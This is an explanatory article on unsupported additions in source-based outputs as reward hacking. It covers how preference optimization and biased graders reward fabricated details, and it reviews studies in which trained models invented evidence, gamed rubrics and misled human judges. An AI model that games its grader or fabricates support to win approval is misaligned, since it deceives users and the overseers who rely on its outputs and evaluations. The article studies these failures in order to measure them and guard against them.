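# Unsupported additions as reward hacking, and what source-based faithfulness metrics can detect

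## Sources, unsupported additions and reward optimization

People often give a language model a text, the *source*, and ask for output based on it, such as a summary of a report, a translation of a letter, or an answer from a set of company documents. Models sometimes add content that the source neither states nor implies. This is an *unsupported addition*, even if it is true.

Some of these additions are plain errors, which models made long before anyone trained them with rewards. But most current models are also trained with a *grader* that scores their outputs and an algorithm that pushes the model toward whatever scores well. If the grader gives higher scores to outputs with additions, the model will learn to make additions. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward goes up in a way that does not serve the goal it stands for.

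Take a source of three sentences:

> The clinic opened in May. It has twelve beds. Two nurses work at night.

"The clinic opened in May and has twelve beds" is a faithful summary even though it leaves out the nurses, because a summary can omit details. Suppose the *generator*, the model that writes the output, then adds "It has shortened waiting times in the district." This is an unsupported addition because the source contains no information about waiting times. "The clinic is staffed around the clock" is harder to classify.

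### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of hallucination

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports everything in the output, and *factuality* is the degree to which the output is true. If the source says the clinic opened in May but it opened in June, "opened in May" is faithful but false. If waiting times did fall, the added sentence is true but unfaithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that extracts clinical notes, which should keep the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. They also distinguish fabricating absent content from suppressing or altering content that is present, which has different causes.

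The usual vocabulary comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls a span of a summary hallucinated if the document does not support it, but exempts paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the source, as "The clinic has two beds" would. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the source, as the sentence about waiting times does.

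Their study also measured how common additions were. Annotators read 500 BBC news articles, each with four machine-written one-sentence summaries and one by the journalist. Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as extrinsic. The range for intrinsic hallucination was 17% to 20%. The journalists' summaries had the highest extrinsic rate, 73%, because they were the articles' introductory sentences and often contained facts that the rest of the text did not repeat. The systems had learned from such sentences, so they could be expected to add things too. Their additions were much less accurate than the journalists', and over 90% of their extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

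A few of the additions were correct. One system, for example, dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may include such additions, and themselves favoured allowing those that improve the summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. That position is reasonable for a sports report and much less so for a medical record. No metric can settle the disagreement, because it is about what the summary is for.

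The two terms have since changed meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with a model's training data, and calls anything the input contradicts or fails to support "intrinsic". The waiting-times sentence is therefore extrinsic under the 2020 definition but intrinsic under the 2025 one. Because the definitions conflict, "contradiction" and "addition" are safer terms.

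Rates of unsupported additions have fallen a great deal. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) converted several annotated collections to one format. On average, annotators had marked 46.6% of the words in summaries by 2020-era systems, against 15.4% in one collection of summaries by later language models and 3.0% in another. The size of the drop is uncertain because the collections differ in documents and annotation rules. Recent models also still make unsupported additions. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) evaluated 1,800 clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the dominant failure for all three.

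### The borderline case

The source mentions nurses at night but not daytime staff, so it does not state that "The clinic is staffed around the clock." Most readers will infer the daytime staff without noticing, because a clinic with night nurses presumably has people there during the day too. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term *circumstantial inference* for information that a text does not state but that a reader derives from circumstantial evidence in it.

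Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give a more exact treatment. Write D for the document, E for knowledge of the outside world, and s for a sentence in the summary. Their main classes rest on *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true:

- D entails s: the document supports the sentence, either explicitly or by implication. "The clinic has more beds than night nurses" is supported by implication.
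- D entails the negation of s: the sentence contradicts the document.
- D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do: the sentence is "out-dependent".
- D entails neither s nor its negation, and D and E together do not entail s: the sentence is fabricated.

The waiting-times sentence is fabricated unless an outside record supports it, in which case it is out-dependent. "Staffed around the clock" is probably out-dependent, but only if general knowledge about clinics is strong enough to count as entailment. A strict annotator could object that a clinic might open only at night, while a lenient one might accept the sentence as a fair inference.

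Such sentences are common enough to matter. Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of the summary sentences written by GPT-5, a model from 2025, were hallucinated, while about 9% of sentences, averaged over the models they tested, were out-dependent. The choice of how much outside knowledge to allow can therefore change the measured rate of additions by more than the clear cases contribute to it. Comparisons of a model before and after training need to allow the same amount both times.

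### How preference optimization works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. *Preference optimization* adjusts those probabilities so that the model more often produces outputs the grader prefers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train a model to follow requests. Then they collect human preferences between pairs of outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any output a single numerical score. Finally, they train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

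The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If it gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

The last stage is a loop:

1. The generator writes one or more outputs for each prompt.
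2. The grader scores them.
3. An algorithm raises the probability of the outputs that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Then the loop starts again with the changed generator.

Suppose the generator writes four summaries of the clinic text, and the grader gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, with the 3 going to the summary that mentions waiting times. The common algorithms use these scores in different ways.

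*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) trains an additional network to predict, at each token, how much reward the finished output will earn. The *advantage* is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep the steps small and the training stable, it stops moving a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its value when the generator wrote the batch.

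*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) compares the four summaries with each other instead of using the prediction network. It subtracts the group's mean score, here 2, and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. In standard GRPO, every token in a summary gets the same advantage, so "opened in May" in the top summary gets as much credit as "shortened waiting times". The algorithm does not identify which of them earned the third point. The difference should emerge over many batches, since "opened in May" also appears in the summaries that scored lower.

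*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the loop. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output, and minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] ),

where π is the generator's probability for an output, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the generator back. If the preferred summary has the waiting-times sentence and the rejected one lacks it, this loss falls as the generator shifts toward the addition. DPO only cares about the gap between the two outputs. Lambert points out that in practice the probability of both often drops, the rejected one faster, and that some researchers think the lost probability goes to text that was in neither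 output. If so, that is another possible route to unsupported content, and one that no grader ever approved.

PPO and GRPO usually come with a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ · KL(generator ‖ starting model).

The training code compares the log-probability of each sampled output under the generator and the starting model. The penalty is large when the generator favours text that the starting model would almost never write. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, though many training runs for mathematical and coding reasoning now omit it.

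The KL penalty discourages distance from the starting model but doesn't check the summary against the source. A fluent, plausible addition may require only a small change from the starting model. If that model already mentions waiting times in one summary out of ten, raising the rate to nine out of ten, with nothing else changed, produces a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), well within the range that ordinary training covers. So a KL penalty may prevent gibberish but do little to prevent unsupported additions.

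### The proxy and the target

The grader's score is a *proxy* for the *target*, which is what the developers want but cannot compute directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the target as a generator's proxy score rises. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as proxies. They optimized generators against these proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They used two optimization methods, PPO and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

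The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). In the best-of-n formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more preference data put off the decline.

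In these experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a generator could reach at a given distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) confirms this pattern with larger models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It adds a rule for how much optimization is safe. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so doubling the safe budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The paper also cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in direct methods such as DPO.

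Lambert explains that the generator gets better at earning the proxy score, even on new prompts, but the score never quite measured what people wanted. This differs from overfitting in the usual sense, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task.

The curve is limited as evidence about additions because the gold score is a single number for overall quality, and faithfulness is only one part of quality. A generator could become more fluent, better organized and less faithful while its score still rises. A rising score is therefore no evidence that additions are holding steady, so they have to be counted directly.

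### When an addition counts as a hack

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that systematically shifts a model toward outputs with a high proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. Applied to unsupported additions, this definition becomes a test with three conditions. The test is slightly looser than the definition because the true objective only has to fail to improve.

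1. **The rate of additions rises with optimization.** Compare the starting model with later checkpoints on the same sources, under the same annotation rule.
2. **The grader scores the additions higher.** Give it the clinic summary with and without the waiting-times sentence and see which one wins.
3. **The intended goal does not improve.** This needs a measure that played no part in the training, such as people checking outputs against their sources.

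The 2020 news summarizers show why the first condition is needed. They added material constantly, but they were trained to imitate reference summaries, so there was no grader to exploit. A model can also start adding more during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the reward, for instance because its longer outputs leave more room for mistakes, or because DPO has shifted probability to unintended outputs. The second condition excludes most of those cases but not all, since a grader may happen to reward an addition that arose for some other reason. The clean experiment is to change the grader so that it no longer favours additions, train again, and see whether the rise disappears.

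People will argue most about the third condition, because it depends on stating the goal first. If the claim about waiting times is true, adding it to the clinic summary may be what the developers hoped for when readers want useful background, but it is still a failure if the job is to report what the document contains.

The test does not require the model to intend anything. When samples that include a sentence about waiting times score higher, the update makes that sentence more likely, even if the model has no representation of the grader.

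## Why graders reward content the source does not support

Suppose a grader compares two summaries of the clinic text that are identical except that one includes the sentence about shortened waiting times. The sentence looks like useful extra information unless the grader notices that the source never mentions waiting times, in which case it looks like an invention. Whether adding it increases the expected reward depends on how often graders notice and how much the sentence raises or lowers the reward in each case.

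### The break-even rule

Let b be the score gained from an addition that the grader accepts, c the score lost from one that the grader detects, and d the probability of detection. Compared with leaving the sentence out, the expected gain from adding it is

(1 − d)b − dc,

which is positive when

d < b / (b + c).

If b = 1 and c = 4, values chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 0.2. An addition has an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if the grader catches one in ten, and an expected loss of 0.5 if the grader catches three in ten. So a grader can penalize a caught addition four times as much as it rewards a missed one and still encourage additions, if it misses more than 80% of them.

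The average detection rate probably makes a grader look safer than it is, because d varies between additions and the ones that earn reward are the plausible ones. Most readers would question a claim that a twelve-bed clinic has a helicopter pad, but few would question a claim about its waiting times.

Pairwise votes also limit how large c can get. Suppose an accepted addition wins 75% of comparisons against the same output without it, and a detected one always loses. Measured from an even chance of winning, b is 0.25 and c is 0.5, so the threshold is one third. If accepted additions always win, the threshold rises to one half. An annotator who thinks an invented symptom disqualifies a medical summary can cast only one vote against it, and that vote counts the same as a vote for nicer wording unless the dataset records the strength of each preference.

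The rule compares adding something with adding nothing. A generator could also add details that the source supports, which is safer, but every source has a limited number of them, and the clinic text has only a handful. Once a summary includes them all, the generator can satisfy a grader that prefers more detail only by making things up.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors from judgment biases. An error occurs when a model judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to see that a response is worse. A bias occurs when something irrelevant to the task, such as a confident tone, changes the verdict without changing the quality of the response. When a response contains unsupported additions, errors lower d and biases raise b.

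### When the grader does not read the source

A grader without the source cannot check faithfulness. It may still object to a claim that sounds false, but that is a test of factuality, and a true or plausible addition will pass. A model judge has the same problem on a smaller scale when a long document doesn't fit into its input, because it cannot tell whether a claim that is absent from the part it was given was added or came from the missing pages.

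When a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, the right response is to ask for it. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that in this extreme case, model judges tend to prefer responses that summarize an imaginary text, and calls this "empty reference bias".

Giving the judge the source may not help much. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that compare two answers to a question about an image, which serves as the source. Removing the image lowered the judges' agreement with human preferences by less than 3 percentage points on one benchmark and less than 5 on the other. For GPT-4o on the first benchmark, agreement fell from 66.5% to 65.5%. Yet when asked the original question directly, the same models often answered correctly and pointed out the mistakes they had missed as judges. These models date from 2025 or earlier,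 and newer ones may interpret images better, but the main problem here was that the judges didn't use visual information they were able to recognize. Some automatic translation metrics also receive the source and still miss added phrases.

People skip the checking too. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, so participants presumably read the cited pages even less often. Paid annotators with instructions may check more often than these ordinary users. But if d were anywhere near 10%, additions would raise the expected reward by a comfortable margin under the illustrative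 numbers above.

Checking a text also takes longer the further it departs from its source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 annotators evaluate answers ranging from pure quotation to free composition. Verifying a sentence took over 40% longer when a model had paraphrased the quotations, and up to three times as long for the freest answers. An annotator with a fixed amount of time per answer will therefore miss more unsupported additions in the freest writing, which also leaves the most room for them.

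### Length and detail as signs of quality

An addition makes an output longer and usually more detailed, and graders often reward both. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studied reward models trained on three preference datasets. The correlation between a response's score and its length was 0.72 for web question answering, 0.55 for technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 0.67 for synthetic dialogue. Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the datasets themselves, so the reward models seem to have magnified a small preference for length.

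The researchers then rebalanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers. The correlation disappeared on the first two datasets but stayed at 0.62 on the third. The reward models also got worse at predicting preferences. On web question answering, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that this reward model had learned little apart from length.

Those were early systems, but the bias has persisted. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, includes pairs of responses that human annotators rated as ties. When judges picked a winner in these pairs, they chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This is better evidence of bias than a plain correlation, because the human ratings make it less likely that the longer response was simply better. The bias varies a lot between judges: GPT-4o-mini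 favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than humans did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less than humans did.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that model judges departed furthest from human preferences on length and vagueness, favouring longer and vaguer responses. The preference for vagueness is hard to reconcile with the idea that detail impresses graders, but vagueness has its own advantage, since it makes unsupported claims hard to catch.

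Length alone is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a response can grow by repeating itself. Zou and colleagues therefore separated length from informativeness, meaning how much an answer offers beyond a minimal reply. They asked GPT-4o, without showing it the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. With GPT-4o as judge, agreement with humans was 59 points lower when humans had chosen the less informative answer than when they had chosen the more informative one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was about 41 points. Equalizing the length of the answers reduced the gaps only to about 45 and 34 points.

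A penalty on length is therefore unlikely to remove the incentive to add content, and it can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a length penalty while training a small model with GRPO. The responses got shorter as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither problem appeared when the model was trained without the penalty.

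### Figures and citations as signs of credibility

Precise details make a claim look researched. "Waiting times fell by 18%" sounds better informed than "waiting times fell", although the clinic text supports neither. *OffsetBias* uses the term *concreteness bias* for judges' tendency to favor responses with numbers, technical terms or authoritative citations. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) concludes that judges that ignore whether such details are correct encourage hallucination.

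Zhou and colleagues tested for this bias and eleven others by inserting one irrelevant feature at a time into existing pairs of responses. A strong model then discarded the pairs in which the insertion had changed which response was better. In one of their examples, a response cites a made-up reference work to support the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They found substantial biases across 18 judges, whose type and strength varied by judge.

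Human voters also reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people comparing answers by two anonymous models with web search. For about 800 conversations, a language model pipeline checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. In a Bradley–Terry model of the votes that included these citation counts, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit advantage in either, on the study's normalized scale, corresponds to winning about 57% of otherwise even contests. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were attached to inferences that went slightly beyond the cited page, so those claims were, strictly speaking, unsupported additions.

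The trial by Ding, Facciani and colleagues gives firmer evidence on trust because it randomly varied the citations participants saw. Answers had no citations, one, or five, and some citations came from other people's unrelated questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Unrelated citations raised trust less than relevant ones, though the paper reports that they still raised it compared with none.

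Model judges have less chance to tell the difference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model preferences on the same pairs of answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers from SciArena and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA. The human annotators could open the cited works, while the four model judges saw only the question and the two answers. The study measured citation diversity, which is higher when an answer spreads its citations over many sources instead of repeating a few, and adjusted for length, number of citations and amount of unique content.

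In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in the relative diversity of an answer's references was associated with a rise in its win rate of 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points among the model judges and 1.8 points among humans. In ResearchQA, the human effect was 11.7 points, larger than that of any model judge, so the two datasets together don't show that models overvalue a varied reference list. In both datasets, humans preferred answers with fewer total citations after controlling for diversity.

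Hou and colleagues also changed only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years cut the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Plausible but wrong past years lowered it more than future years did. Swapping web addresses between references, so that links didn't match titles, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges' preferences depended much more on how the list looked than on whether its links were right. A generator could satisfy such a judge with a tidy list of real papers that don't support its claims.

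### Reference texts with facts from elsewhere

Some graders compare the output with a *reference text*, usually a summary or answer by a human expert. This works badly if the expert used information that isn't in the source. Suppose the reference for the clinic text is "The twelve-bed clinic, which cost two million euros, opened in May." A faithful summary cannot mention the cost, because the source doesn't give it. A generator that guesses "two million euros" gets credit for matching the reference, and a grader that looks only at the reference may penalize the faithful summary as incomplete.

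The break-even rule still applies if d is the probability that the guess fails to match the reference. With b = 1 and c = 4, a guess has to be right more than 80% of the time to raise the expected score. But some metrics count only how much of the reference the output reproduces. A wrong guess then loses no points (c = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. A rubric written from such a reference has the same problem, especially if most of its items reward including content.

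A large share of a dataset's reference summaries can contain facts that are not in the source, as with the journalists' summaries of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues examined. A metric that compares a model's output with those summaries would reward the model for guessing these outside facts. Giving the grader the source too would not remove this reward if the score still depended on matching the reference.

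### Usefulness and citation support in search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the best-known comparison of how useful answers seem with how well their cited sources support them. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial services in February and March 2023. The queries included real Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators rated, on a five-point scale, whether each response was "a helpful and informative answer" before they compared its statements with the cited pages.

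*Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5% across the four services.

| Service | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
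| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Perceived usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, and the service with the least accurate citations seemed the most helpful.

That number is striking, but it could easily change because it is based on only four averages, and the usefulness ratings span less than a third of a point. Recall is also the more relevant measure for unsupported additions, since a bad link can lower precision even when the claim next to it is well supported. The correlation between usefulness and recall, calculated from the same table, is only about −0.5, and it is negative only because of YouChat. Among the other three services, those rated more useful had higher recall.

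In Liu and colleagues' explanation, services whose statements stuck closely to the wording of the cited pages had higher precision, but the copied text often failed to answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat reproduced accurate material about biological evolution. This explanation doesn't require annotators to like invented content, but the study does establish that annotators who hadn't yet checked the sources gave high marks to answers with a great deal of unsupported content. The average usefulness rating was 4.50 out of 5.

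The Search Arena votes and the regressions on SciArena and ResearchQA have a related weakness. A longer answer or one with more varied citations may come from a better model and cover the question better, and a regression can adjust only for the features the researchers measured. None of these three studies took an answer, added one unsupported sentence, and asked graders to choose between the two versions. They show that graders often favour features that tend to come with additions, but they do not measure b for an addition itself and cannot show that a generator trained on such votes would start to add more unsupported content.

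### When graders do check

Graders who look at the source often choose the less informative output. In one of the two benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used, human annotators preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. The researchers also had model judges correct both answers against the image before comparing the originals with the corrected version. This reduced the judges' bias toward informative answers by up to 17% and improved their agreement with humans by up to 9.8%.

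Random citations also seem to lose their advantage when people check them. In the trust experiment, answers with random citations that participants had checked received an average rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. The difference was not significant, and people who check citations may be more sceptical to begin with.

A useful answer also does not need additions. Annotators in the study by Worledge and colleagues, who were instructed to value concision, marked down many quotation-based answers for being too long. They preferred rewritten answers that condensed the sources without adding new claims, which averaged 33 words against 57 for the quoted ones. In a separate survey of 200 people, respondents preferred search engines to language models without citations for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from.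 For such questions, people may well prefer a clumsy extract to a smooth answer. A grader who scored only support would go further and favour copying, even when the copied text was irrelevant, as Bing Chat's was.

Graders can still favour longer answers when they have access to the source, however. Hou and colleagues analysed two datasets in which the human annotators could open the cited works. In SciArena, the annotators showed no reliable preference for longer answers. In ResearchQA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a win rate 21.4 points higher, about twice the increase for any of the model judges. The two groups of annotators followed different procedures and compared different models, so length may have been a better sign of quality in one dataset than in the other. The ResearchQA annotators may also have opened fewer of the sources.

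## What training does to unsupported content

If a grader favours additions, a generator trained on its scores should produce more additions. To test this, researchers need to count the unsupported content in the generator's outputs before and after training, and few have done so for tasks with a source. Several of the best-known results come from tasks without a source, so they can only show a rise in false claims.

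### Early cases

Image captioning provided an early example, with the photograph as the source. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Anna Rohrbach and colleagues counted the objects that captions named but the photographs did not contain. Developers at the time often trained captioning models first to imitate human captions and then, through reinforcement learning, to score higher on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's phrases with those in several human captions of the same image. Reinforcement learning raised CIDEr scores, but the resulting models generally named more absent objects.

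A plausible reason is that CIDEr, like other metrics that compare output with reference texts, rewards guessing. If most photographs of a laid table include a fork, a model that guesses there is a fork will usually match a mention of one in at least one reference caption.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human comparisons. People rated the resulting summaries above those of models that had only imitated human ones, including on accuracy. But when the researchers optimized much harder against the reward model, its scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. One post came from a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, and the over-optimized summary ends with a plea to change a "policy" that has nothing to do with the post. This is an unsupported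 addition with a high reward, but the paper offers it as an example and does not count such cases.

In *FLAME* (2024), Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues did count false claims, and found that the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by preference optimization made models better at following instructions but often made their biographies and other long answers less accurate. They blamed two causes, only the second of which involves a grader: fine-tuning on human-written answers teaches a model to state facts it never learned, and reward models favour longer, more detailed answers.

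*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports the result closest to source-based work. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages, then asked people to judge its answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1%. The researchers read the model's arguments and found that it defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, but they did not measure how much more often it invented evidence than before training.

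### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Many developers now use rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions. Half of the paper covers judges that misapply the rubric, and the other half covers rubrics that leave things out even when the judge applies them well. For the second half, the researchers used their stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

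They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what each one asks for:

| Criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Has good style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
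| Leaves out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows are "presence" criteria, which carry 90.2% of the weight, and the last two are "absence" criteria, which carry 8.6%. Satisfaction of presence criteria rose by 14.9 percentage points, while satisfaction of absence criteria fell by 2.0. When these changes are multiplied by their weights, presence criteria account for practically all of the 13.5-point gain in the rubric score.

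The imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can list the facts a good answer should contain but cannot list every way an answer might go wrong. A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers more errors, but the first false claim fails it and further false claims add no penalty. The untrained model already failed most of these criteria, so in many answers guessing at another fact could do little to lower the score, and c in the break-even rule was close to zero.

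Mahmoud and colleagues then had three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compare the answers from before and after training. When these judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. A correctness score of 5 meant one or two false claims and a 3 meant three or four, so the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 probably means about one more false claim per answer.

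Part of the disagreement comes from the judges' instructions. Under the rubric-free prompt, judges had to count false claims and score an answer with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a judge without this instruction might have penalized mistakes less. The judges were also all language models, although all three agreed on the direction of every main change.

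The researchers repeated the evaluation on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Completeness again rose (by 0.84) and correctness fell (by 0.42). They describe the smaller effects as consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But they reused the same trained model rather than training a new one on HealthBench rubrics, so training on more balanced criteria cannot explain the smaller fall in correctness. The conversations may have been easier to answer or called for shorter answers.

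The paper calls its evidence for the mechanism correlational. It includes only one run of each configuration and no retraining with changed weights, which would be the obvious test.

The tasks also had no source document, so the experiment shows factual drift and not unfaithfulness in the strict sense. It's unclear how well the result carries over to summarization. A medical model that has to "state a specific fact" from memory must guess if it doesn't know it. A summarizer can usually find the fact in the source, and a rubric full of presence criteria might just make it copy more. The incentive to invent would return if the rubric rewarded facts that the source lacks, which would happen if someone wrote the rubric from a reference summary that contained outside facts.

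### Rewarding only the final answer

A reward can also omit the supporting text. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical agent that, unlike a summarizer, chooses its own sources. It searches guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical relationships, then writes a cited summary of the evidence and answers the question.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 38,000 examples from stronger models, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported evidence. They then trained it with GRPO. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

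Accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. On 800 of the questions, the "fabrication rate" rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. This is the share of claims in the evidence summary that had no citation or had citations that did not support them. The summaries also covered less of the evidence that physicians had identified as important. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the researchers report that a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

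The overall quality score, an average of five ratings by GPT-5.5, hid the damage:

| | Correctness | Relevance | Consistency | Factual support | Avoiding overclaims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.78 | 3.55 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| After | 4.38 | 3.85 | 4.20 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3.65 |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would have concluded that the agent had improved. Training did not use the averaged score, so a metric kept separate from training is not enough if it mixes faithfulness with qualities that are improving.

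Chen and colleagues explain that the agent rewarded only for correct answers learned to answer from memory and write the justification afterwards. When they tested this by replacing the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, that agent lost 5 points of accuracy, while a version whose reward also depended on a citation check lost 17. The first agent evidently relied much less on the documents it retrieved.

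GRPO credits every token in a successful attempt equally, so a careless evidence summary gets the same reward as a careful one if the agent can answer correctly without the evidence. The questions came from medical exams and similar benchmarks, and a model can often answer such questions from memory. Answering from memory would work much less well for questions about a company's private files, which the agent would have to read.

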